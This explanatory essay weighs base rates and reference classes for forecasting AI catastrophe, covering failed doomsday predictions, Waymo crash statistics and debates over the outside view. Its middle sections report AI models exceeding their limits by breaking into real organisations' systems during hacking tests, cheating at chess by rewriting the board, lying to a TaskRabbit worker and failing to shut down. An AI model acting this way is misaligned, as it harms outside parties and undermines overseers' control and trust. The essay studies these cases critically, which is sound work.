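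### The same alarms, judged by sceptics

Sceptics have made their own count, with the opposite result. To predict how the alarm over climate change would end, the forecasting researchers Green and Scott Armstrong collected 71 possible comparisons from experts and the literature, as Green reported in *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011). They kept 26 in which people had forecast a human catastrophe from damage to the environment, experts and politicians had endorsed the forecast, and someone had called for strong action. They judged all 26 forecasts to be wrong. Governments acted in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong thought the action did harm in 20 of them.

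At least five of their false alarms appear as real risks in Hansen and Tickner's table: acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon, mercury in fish, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. They also include leaded petrol, and *Forecasting global climate change* claims there is no evidence that lead from exhausts was harmful in practice. That claim is wrong, and leaded petrol is one of Alexander's main examples of an ignored danger. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found that they had coded the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. Researchers believe it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

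Gelman liked the idea of learning from comparisons but thought these were badly chosen and badly coded. Radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while climate change could affect whole countries. The difference would be even greater for extinction. Green and Armstrong forecast that temperatures would stay within half a degree of their 2013 level for the rest of the century, but 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2013.

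Green and Armstrong disagree with Hansen and Tickner partly because they ask different questions. Green and Armstrong ask whether the predicted disaster happened, while Hansen and Tickner ask whether there was a real hazard. On acid rain, both sides cite the same American research programme. Green and Armstrong write that it found little environmental damage and no harm to people. Hansen and Tickner write that it found damage in some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests weren't known to be affected. Both statements can be true. For extinction, Green and Armstrong's question is the right one, because an AI accident that killed a hundred people would prove the hazard real without making the forecast of extinction right.

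### The record of doomsday forecasts

Arithmetic gives the strong argument some support. The world can end only once, so if 200 people have forecast its end from 200 different causes, at most one can be right, and their average chance of being right can't be more than 0.5 percent. Someone who knows nothing else about a new forecast should therefore give it a low probability.

But a sceptic who has established a low prior still has to look at the evidence about AI. A prior of 0.5 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 199. Evidence that is twenty times as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false would raise those odds to 20 to 199, or about 9 percent.

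*Red teaming existential risk from AI* contains the sceptical argument that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate "ought to start from zero". Zero can't work as a prior, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. A person who started there would never raise their estimate, even while watching the catastrophe happen. The essay itself describes the zero as only "mild comfort". Other writers have tried to estimate a small but positive rate, for example from past inventions that threatened human survival.

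Anyone who looks back on extinction forecasts will find that they failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to look back. People disagree about how much this matters. Suppose a ship's captain crosses a bay ten times without hitting a mine. The ship would survive ten crossings about 60 percent of the time if the chance of sinking on each were 5 percent, but only about 0.1 percent of the time if it were 50 percent. The captain therefore has strong evidence that the bay is fairly safe, even though a drowned captain couldn't have drawn any conclusion. But a historian who interviews only captains who survived ten crossings will hear of ten safe crossings from each, however many mines there are.

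Humanity's survival is evidence that the dangers so far have been small if humanity is like the captain, but much weaker evidence if it is like one of the historian's captains. The captain's reasoning seems more natural, but it depends on how many dangerous periods humanity has survived. A cult leader's failed prophecy doesn't count, because nothing dangerous was happening. Decades with large nuclear arsenals do count, but there have been only a few.

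The record of lesser disasters doesn't have this problem, because survivors can count them, but it depends on how one scores a near miss. Mueller cites a British prime minister's prediction, made after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and counts it as a failure. Strictly it was, but the next war killed tens of millions of people, so the prediction is a poor example for anyone arguing that there was nothing to fear.

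Mueller's other examples include H. G. Wells, who wrote that the end of life was "close at hand" and inescapable, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Forecasts this certain are easy to score, but most recent warnings about AI are not certain. Mueller himself refers to a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade. If humanity survives the decade, that will only slightly favor an estimate of zero over one of 10 percent, because survival is just 1.11 times as probable if the chance was zero (1 divided by 0.9).

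The Pessimists Archive asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit that he had been wrong, and answers that he never will. The complaint has some force. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe should be willing to name a date. But if the forecast gives only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, reaching that date safely is only weak evidence against it. It would help more if both sides made predictions about smaller events that will happen sooner. Hinton's prediction of a blackout is one example, and people will be able to check it at the end of 2027.

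### Warnings that people heeded

A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the Y2K bug as examples of experts predicting things that never happened. Governments agreed to ban CFCs, the chemicals responsible for ozone depletion. Someone who compares the original warning with today's skin cancer figures but ignores the ban will call the warning a false alarm.

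The Y2K bug is harder to judge. Older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But another reader of the same essay remembered that about half of small businesses had done nothing, and had expected serious damage from those businesses alone. A third reader suggested that they used standard software that its makers had already fixed. Unless the warning had protected these businesses in this way, the engineers had overestimated the danger.

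Acting on a false warning can also do serious harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu that resembled the virus of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count this as one of their four false alarms, but they doubt that the decision was a mistake, because every new strain of flu known at the time had led to a major epidemic.

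Comparing people who took a precaution with people who did not can show whether it prevented a disaster, as with small businesses and the Y2K bug. If governments impose strict controls on AI and no catastrophe follows, supporters and opponents of the controls will both be able to claim they were right. A comparison would require some countries to go without controls, and a catastrophe that began in one of them might spread to others.

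## Accidents involving AI: from a story to a rate

People on both sides also argue from stories about AI systems themselves. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, nobody can scientifically determine the odds of AI killing humanity, but some AI agents have recently acted "autonomously and maliciously", much like the rogue systems that people fear. Readers can easily substitute such stories for the missing odds.

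Sceptics have their own stories, and the best known is about chatbots that kept answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. Chatbots answer so many questions that anyone who looks for an absurd answer will find one, whether the model is weak or strong. This mistake happens partly because language models process text in chunks that are usually several letters long, which makes it hard for them to count letters. A model that makes such mistakes may still be good at breaking into computers.

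### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are one of the few kinds of AI for which people can check accident stories against a rate. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. A video of that attempt spread on social media. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

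Waymo publishes a figure that seems to contradict the ban. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected at the human rate. Waymo calculated this itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, anyone can download the data, and the method has passed peer review.

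The ban and the figure don't conflict. The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes in which someone was hurt, so it would have missed these incidents even if they had happened on a side street. Judging the ban requires knowing how often Waymo cars enter closed roads relative to the number of closures they encounter. Three entries in 100 closures would be alarming, while three in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. The state had more than a video to go on, since it cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures, but these don't give a rate without the number of closures the cars encountered.

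Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and one or two more or fewer would change the rate a great deal. The comparison group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's result doesn't show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

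Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Most of the reduction does not depend on this correction, however, because crashes that set off an airbag, for which Waymo makes no such adjustment, were also 82 percent rarer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made an independent check. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by city, which differ from Waymo's:

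| City | Injury crashes, by Waymo's calculation | Police-reportable crashes, by the IIHS's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is based on a small sample. The two calculations also cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both show a large reduction overall, which is good evidence that the cars are safer on city streets, but "82 percent" is more precise than the evidence supports.

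Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by warning against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. Judging cars by data over millions of miles is good advice where the data exist, but the IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because mileage for the other companies was not available. The public therefore has no comparable rate to consider when another company's car crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes a warning from the study that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" as driverless fleets expand.

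### Four intrusions during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found the three incidents, which occurred in six of the runs.

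In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from many kinds of training and testing besides hacking exercises. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe. The total was four incidents in seven runs.

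Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The two counts include almost the same intrusions, but the second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because most of the 481 million runs gave the model little or no opportunity to attack anyone. To estimate how often a model attacks a real system when it can, one would have to count only the hacking exercises in which the connection was actually open. There may have been far fewer than 141,006 of those, which would make the rate higher.

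The numerator is uncertain too. One outside company built all the exercises in which the intrusions occurred, and four of the seven runs attacked the same target. Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, these events have a common cause, so an analyst could reasonably count them as seven events, four or even one.

Anthropic's researchers got closer to a useful rate by recreating the situation and running it many times. In one recreation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. These figures measure how models act once they are in such a situation, so forecasting future incidents also requires knowing how often the situation arises. If the company ran ten times as many tests with the newer models and made the same mistake at the same rate per test, it should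 expect almost four times as many incidents. The recreations were also simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

Re-running an incident can cast doubt on a reassuring story as well as an alarming one. In July Anthropic reported that its most recent model had stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was real. The company thought this was consistent with newer models behaving better, though it warned against concluding much from three cases. When researchers later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

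Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had blamed the intrusions mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real.

The four incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, and that Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. The company found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI systems have hostile plans of their own, and "recklessly" would describe them better than Axios's "maliciously".

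The incidents also don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, where models have safeguards that these tests left out and users rarely ask for a cyberattack. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

### Scheming models and talking apes

Many earlier stories about misbehaving AI came from tests that researchers had set up to look for it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise this research on whether models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that people don't want them to have. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

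A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers noted impressive moments like this without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

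Summerfield and his colleagues think research on scheming makes similar mistakes. Their clearest example is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. *The New York Times* retold it in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model couldn't. OpenAI did not publish the instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

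A percentage can still mislead if researchers have defined the event badly. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and his colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also classed some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally have been playing badly.

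Other studies lack a comparison that could rule out an ordinary explanation. A model given conflicting instructions might follow them inconsistently whatever the subject. When the instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, and the model sometimes fails to shut down, people interpret the failure as an attempt to survive. Nobody would worry about the same inconsistency if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. Summerfield and his colleagues want researchers to compare such cases and, when they present a striking example, to report how often the behaviour occurs. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

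They also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is terrible. They reply that when a tennis player calls a ball out that was in, it could be a mistake or part of a habit of cheating, and only more calls will show which. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect. AI models improve every few months and chimpanzees don't, so waiting for a perfect study has a drawback.

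A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies replied that rigorous comparisons are essential for finding out how likely a model is to misbehave. But he defended describing models in terms of beliefs and goals. He argued that if a model plays a character, the character's goals still matter because users normally deal with that character.

The critics' objection to contrived scenarios applies less to the 2026 intrusions, because nobody invented a story to tempt the models into attacking a real company. But the intrusions strengthen the warning from Summerfield and his colleagues against reading a model's written reasoning as a record of what it thinks, a mistake Anthropic made in July. The critics mostly feared that researchers would see plots where there were none, but in this case taking the reasoning literally made the model look more innocent.

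### Why incident databases don't give rates

Databases of AI incidents replace a single story with hundreds, but they rely on news reports, so they count only the incidents that people notice and disclose. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Anthropic had looked for these intrusions only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Intrusions that began in January therefore became public between July and September, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge caused partly by increased searching.

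Suppose there are 200 serious incidents every year, and the share that becomes public rises from 5 to 20 percent. The database will show an increase from 10 to 40 incidents, although the true number has stayed the same. If the true number doubled while the share that companies disclosed halved, the database would show no change.

Collisions involving driverless cars are reported more fully than those involving human drivers. Waymo must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and in 41 percent of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers don't tell the police about some 60 percent of crashes that damage only property, so comparing the raw counts would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. Researchers can correct for this because they have estimates of the unreported share and records of the miles driven. To do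 the same for AI agents, they would need to know how many incidents go unreported and how many tasks or hours of work the agents complete. That count of tasks or hours is the missing equivalent of the reactor-years used to calculate nuclear accident rates.

### When one case is enough

A single case can refute a claim of certainty, as Alexander says of existence proofs. The first time a model attacked a real company during a simulated exercise, it disproved the claim that this would never happen, however many exercises had been run without an attack. The researcher who replied to *Lessons from a Chimp* made a similar point about deliberate searches for failures. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, one violation disproves the claim, and a control group adds little. One chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" likewise refutes the claim that chatbots have stopped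 making elementary mistakes.

A case cited as evidence must have happened the way people describe it. The TaskRabbit story, for example, can't show that GPT-4 would think of hiring a human by itself, because a researcher suggested it.

A single case can also count heavily against the claim that something almost never happens, if we know how many opportunities it had to happen. If the chance of such an intrusion had been one in ten billion per run, the probability of seeing even one in 481 million runs would have been under 5 percent.

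Uneventful runs can put an upper limit on an event's rate, though they can't prove the event impossible. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Anthropic found nothing worse than the four incidents in 481 million transcripts, which puts the rate of worse events below about 1 in 160 million runs. That limit holds only if the scan missed nothing and future runs resemble past ones. The first scan did miss something, and the models and the tasks people give them are changing quickly.

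## Which past events AI should be compared with

A base rate taken from AI's own record covers only things that AI has had the chance to do. To estimate the probability of something it has never done, such as killing millions of people, one has to use a base rate from other events. People disagree about which events to use, partly because of the reference class problem, which philosophers have known about since the nineteenth century.

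### One event, many classes

Suppose a country's records cover 10,000 sixty-year-old smokers, 200 of whom died within a year, and 10,000 sixty-year-old marathon runners, 40 of whom died within a year. A sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both groups, so his base rate could be 2 percent or 0.4 percent. The rate among people who do both could differ from either figure. If the records include 50 of them, anywhere from 0 to 40 could have died, so their death rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

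The logician John Venn pointed out that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. The reference class problem is that these classes have different base rates, and the data don't show which one to use for a single case. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule doesn't help with a smoker who runs marathons, because neither the class of smokers nor the class of marathon runners contains the other, and too few people do both to give a reliable rate.

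In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects versions of the main rival definitions of probability as well as the definition based on frequency. In his view, a smoker has no single true probability of dying until someone names a reference class, much as a train has no speed until someone says relative to what. A doctor or an insurer still has to decide which class to act on.

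*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that it is easier to choose which past cases to compare with when there are many predictions to make. An insurer with a million customers can take two competing models and check which was more accurate for the customers on whom their predictions differ. This method can't settle the choice for a single case such as human extinction, which can happen only once.

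### Where the outside view has worked

Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school textbook. As he recalled in *McKinsey Quarterly*, the members privately estimated that finishing a draft would take one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. According to *The outside view*, a chapter of Jason Collins's course notes, the expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished, the rest had taken seven to ten years, and this team was slightly below average. The expert had known this when he made an estimate similar to everyone else's. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

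Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their forecasts are then too optimistic because they are based on plans and scenarios. Experiments support this. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, which they said was usual for them.

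Planners have used the same method on public works. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its early use on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh and compares cost data from 70 years of transport projects.

The best evidence from politics comes from the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters who said they had used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. That could be because better forecasters like the method, so training is a stronger test. *Better forecasting*, also from Collins's course, reports that training in comparison classes and base rates improved accuracy by about 10 percent. But training in exploring assumptions and thinking through scenarios improved it by about as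 much. The tournament therefore supports using base rates but doesn't show that they work better than careful thought about the details.

The outside view works when cases that look alike also share hidden causes. Tram lines, for example, go over budget for similar reasons, even if the planners don't know what they are. Researchers have tested the outside view on homework, shopping, construction and political questions that mostly had answers within a year or so. Nobody has tested it on unprecedented events decades away.

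### Five classes for AI

What people call AI often determines which past events they compare it with. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton describes AI systems as new beings that will soon be much smarter than people. Someone who calls AI a technology, an industry or a fad is comparing it with a different set of events, which has a different record.

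Schlott and Andreessen both group AI with earlier technologies that frightened people and then improved their lives. AI has much in common with those technologies, since companies sell it, users discover its faults, and governments regulate it after it has hurt someone. But no earlier technology could make plans of its own. This comparison is reassuring about extinction, since no invention has caused it, but less reassuring about mass death, because cigarettes and guns have killed millions.

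Mueller and the editorial writers at Issues & Insights compare warnings about AI with failed predictions of doom. A blogger called taw went further on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded. He grouped the belief that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, "be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of zero. Other readers replied that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world, so the rate depends on which events one counts.

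This is the most reassuring of the five classes, but its members have only one thing in common, which is that somebody predicted something dramatic. A prophecy from scripture and a warning based on tests of AI models would come true or fail for unrelated reasons. The class is good evidence of how readily people predict disaster, so it should lower one's confidence in a warning that rests only on someone's say-so, but much less in one that rests on measurements.

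Russell and Bhardwaj both compare AI with nuclear power, which belongs to the class of hazardous industries, although neither uses that class to work out a rate for AI. Like AI developers, these industries run complicated systems under commercial pressure, and their accidents are rare but severe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that the damage from a plane crash or a meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas an AI system that sought power would try to defeat the people containing it. The class has no accidents of that kind, so it implies that serious accidents will happen and that people will bring each one to an end.

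Whether AI still fits this class is partly a question of evidence. Carlsmith lists behaviour that should worry people if early systems show it, such as lying, breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. In the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access while pursuing an assigned task, so the intrusions look more like industrial accidents than the start of a struggle for control.

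The computer scientist Andrew Ng calls AI "the new electricity", and Narayanan and Kapoor have described it as a normal technology in the same sense. Like electricity, AI is useful in almost every industry, and firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from it. But electric current has no goals, and engineers understood it far better than anyone now understands a large neural network. The class of general-purpose technologies points to great change spread over decades, with accidents but no catastrophe. The class is also biased towards good outcomes, because economists apply the label after a technology has proved widely useful.

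### A more capable species

The most alarming comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas and chimpanzees, and the survival of both now depends on what humans do. Russell calls the worry that AI could put humans in the same position the "gorilla problem", and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have made similar arguments.

To consider whether people can control AI, Hinton asks how often less intelligent things have controlled more intelligent ones. In Kantrowitz's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2026 podcast episode, he asked his host how many cases the host knew of in which "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". The answer was zero, according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Hinton had earlier allowed one exception, a baby that controls its mother. According to Fortune (2025), he therefore wants developers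 to give AI something like maternal instincts.

Zero cases out of a great many would be a striking record, but there are fewer independent cases than there seem to be. In nearly every pair that comes to mind, the much smarter party is human, whether the other is a cow, a dog or a chimpanzee. The record is therefore close to a single case, the rise of humans.

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. He also notes that a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology explain much of human dominance. This may not be very reassuring about AI, since developers train it on a large part of what humans have written.

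The chimpanzee example refutes the claim that the smarter party always takes over. It doesn't refute Hinton's narrower claim that the less smart party rarely stays in charge, because the mice don't control the chimpanzees either. A better counterexample would be a case where the less intelligent party holds power. Burt suggests slavery and political oppression in one of the two letters to *The Guardian* published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Slave owners were no cleverer than the people they enslaved, so weapons, laws and organisation can secure control without any advantage in intelligence. But there was no large gap in intelligence between the two groups, and Hinton asked about large gaps.

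Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train AI. He remains worried about whether they can control enough of it. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future but are still alive, although humans have driven many other species extinct. The comparison is therefore a stronger warning about lasting loss of control than about extinction.

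### Reference class tennis

The dispute over which class to use has led to a dispute over whether to argue from such comparisons at all. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed another class, the rare moments when growth sped up. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next phase would double every one to two weeks. Even if the class is right, four cases are too few to establish that number. Dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times from about three weeks to three months.

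Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls disputes over which past events to use for comparison "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect the future to resemble the past will look foolish. He argues that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class that turned out to fit. He would rather reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

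Yudkowsky objects mainly to using the outside view to end an argument. For a student's homework, a forecaster may have hundreds of similar cases and can reasonably disregard the student's reasons why this time will be different. Hanson had four cases, very unlike one another, and had warned that people who argue from the details of AI are usually showing off what they know. Yudkowsky thinks the homework experiments don't support that warning.

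Hanson replied that he had debated the details at length, so he could hardly be trying to end the discussion. He thought the inside and outside views differ in degree, depending on how well grounded their concepts are, and he wanted to see the track record of forecasters who had relied on concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually shut down debate, but thought the post he was criticising had done so. Hanson also thought previous examples of contact were the obvious guide to meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extrapolate the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

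Yudkowsky later gave three signs of reference class tennis: everyone has a different favourite class, the new event differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, and the speaker uses the class to cut off counterarguments. A critic answered that Yudkowsky was playing too, by putting AI in the class of things best understood through their details. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic bald is a hair colour. But the critic had a point, because causal reasoning about events decades away also has a track record, which nobody has scored.

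Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists at least eight things that people called the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list for the inside view. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, and complained that the others benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting, which had been tested.

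One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", but that this is no reason to drop them. The reviewer thought the slogan had made some conversations worse. Kokotajlo answered that others had found it helpful, and that a poll might settle the matter. Another reader still found the terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms.

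A third reader defended the looser usage with an example. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence just as computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the human brain. But Bostrom had said in 1998 that AI reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had called the best machines of his day insect-like. Intelligent people seem to compare AI to insects too readily. Someone objected that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and the reader agreed that careful measurements would make the old cases less relevant. A few past mistakes can be a good reason to check a claim, even if they are too few to estimate how often such claims are wrong.

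Kokotajlo's advice is sound for arguments about AI catastrophe, whether or not one agrees with banning a phrase. Someone who has used a reference class can list its cases for others to check, while someone who only finds the idea of an AI takeover too strange to believe has no such list.

### Can extinction have a class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class, though they accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class. Tetlock defends the use of reference classes even for events that seem unique. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less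 like any past event than a Greek exit was. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these bears on what matters most, which is whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

People can sometimes estimate the rate of an event that nobody has observed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often an impact would cause a global catastrophe, though nobody has directly observed one. No known law connects the frequency of small AI accidents with that of large ones. This makes the argument against using base rates strongest for extinction and weaker for lesser disasters, such as AI-driven attacks on power grids, which more closely resemble past events.

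Narayanan and Kapoor distrust high estimates because AI has no reference class, but that is equally a reason to distrust low ones. Some people who expect AI to change everything also think it has no reference class, and they conclude that estimates based on past events may be too low. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that normal base rates may be far too conservative now that AI can draft an academic paper in an afternoon.

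One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that several imperfect classes can still put bounds on a prior. Someone who can't choose between classes can give each a weight, *w*, according to how apt it seems, and average their base rates, *r*:

prior = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

A prior calculated as a weighted average of base rates must lie between the lowest rate and the highest. For example, if three reference classes have hypothetical rates of 0.1, 1 and 20 percent and weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the prior is about 2.3 percent. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the class with the least weight. Anyone who wants a prior below 1 percent has to give that class a weight of less than 5 percent, and should be able to justify doing so.

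This is a useful constraint, but the bounds are weaker than they look. The weights come from judgement, and cutting the alarming class's weight from 10 percent to 1 percent, with the difference going to the lowest class, reduces the prior from 2.3 percent to about 0.5 percent. A more basic problem is that the average can mislead if the list of classes omits a relevant one. The smoker who runs marathons belongs to classes with death rates of 0.4 and 2 percent, but the rate for people like him could be as high as 80 percent. AI may be a similar combination. It is a technology that companies develop in a hurry, and it may come to exceed its makers in ability, so its risk need not lie between the rates for technologies and for species.

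Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class gives a base rate reliable enough to justify a costly policy by itself. They object only to using such estimates in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic exercise. But a government that does nothing about AI is also acting on a view of the risk. As Carlsmith puts it, people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. A range of estimates with explicit weights is a better basis for such a bet than an unstated estimate.

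### Four tests for a class

Some reference classes are still better than others, and four tests help identify the better ones. The first is causal relevance, which means that the members of a class should share whatever would produce the outcome in the new case. A smoker's risk of death, for example, is better estimated from other smokers than from people whose surnames start with the same letter.

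Researchers should also choose the list of cases before learning how they turned out, as they would in a fair count of warnings. Otherwise a sceptic could leave out leaded petrol, which proved harmful, and a worrier could leave out saccharin, which did not.

The comparison should include enough separate cases that chance has little effect on the rate. With none or one, the rate mostly reflects luck. The rate should also change little when the definition of the events changes. The rates for nuclear accidents vary about fivefold with the method of counting, which is tolerable for an estimate that would otherwise be a guess. If a small change of wording changes the rate a hundredfold, the rate mostly reflects the choice of wording.

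| Class | Shares the relevant cause? | Can someone fix the list in advance? | Enough separate cases? | Stable under small changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Partly | Yes | Yes | No: "all inventions" and "inventions whose makers feared disaster" differ greatly |
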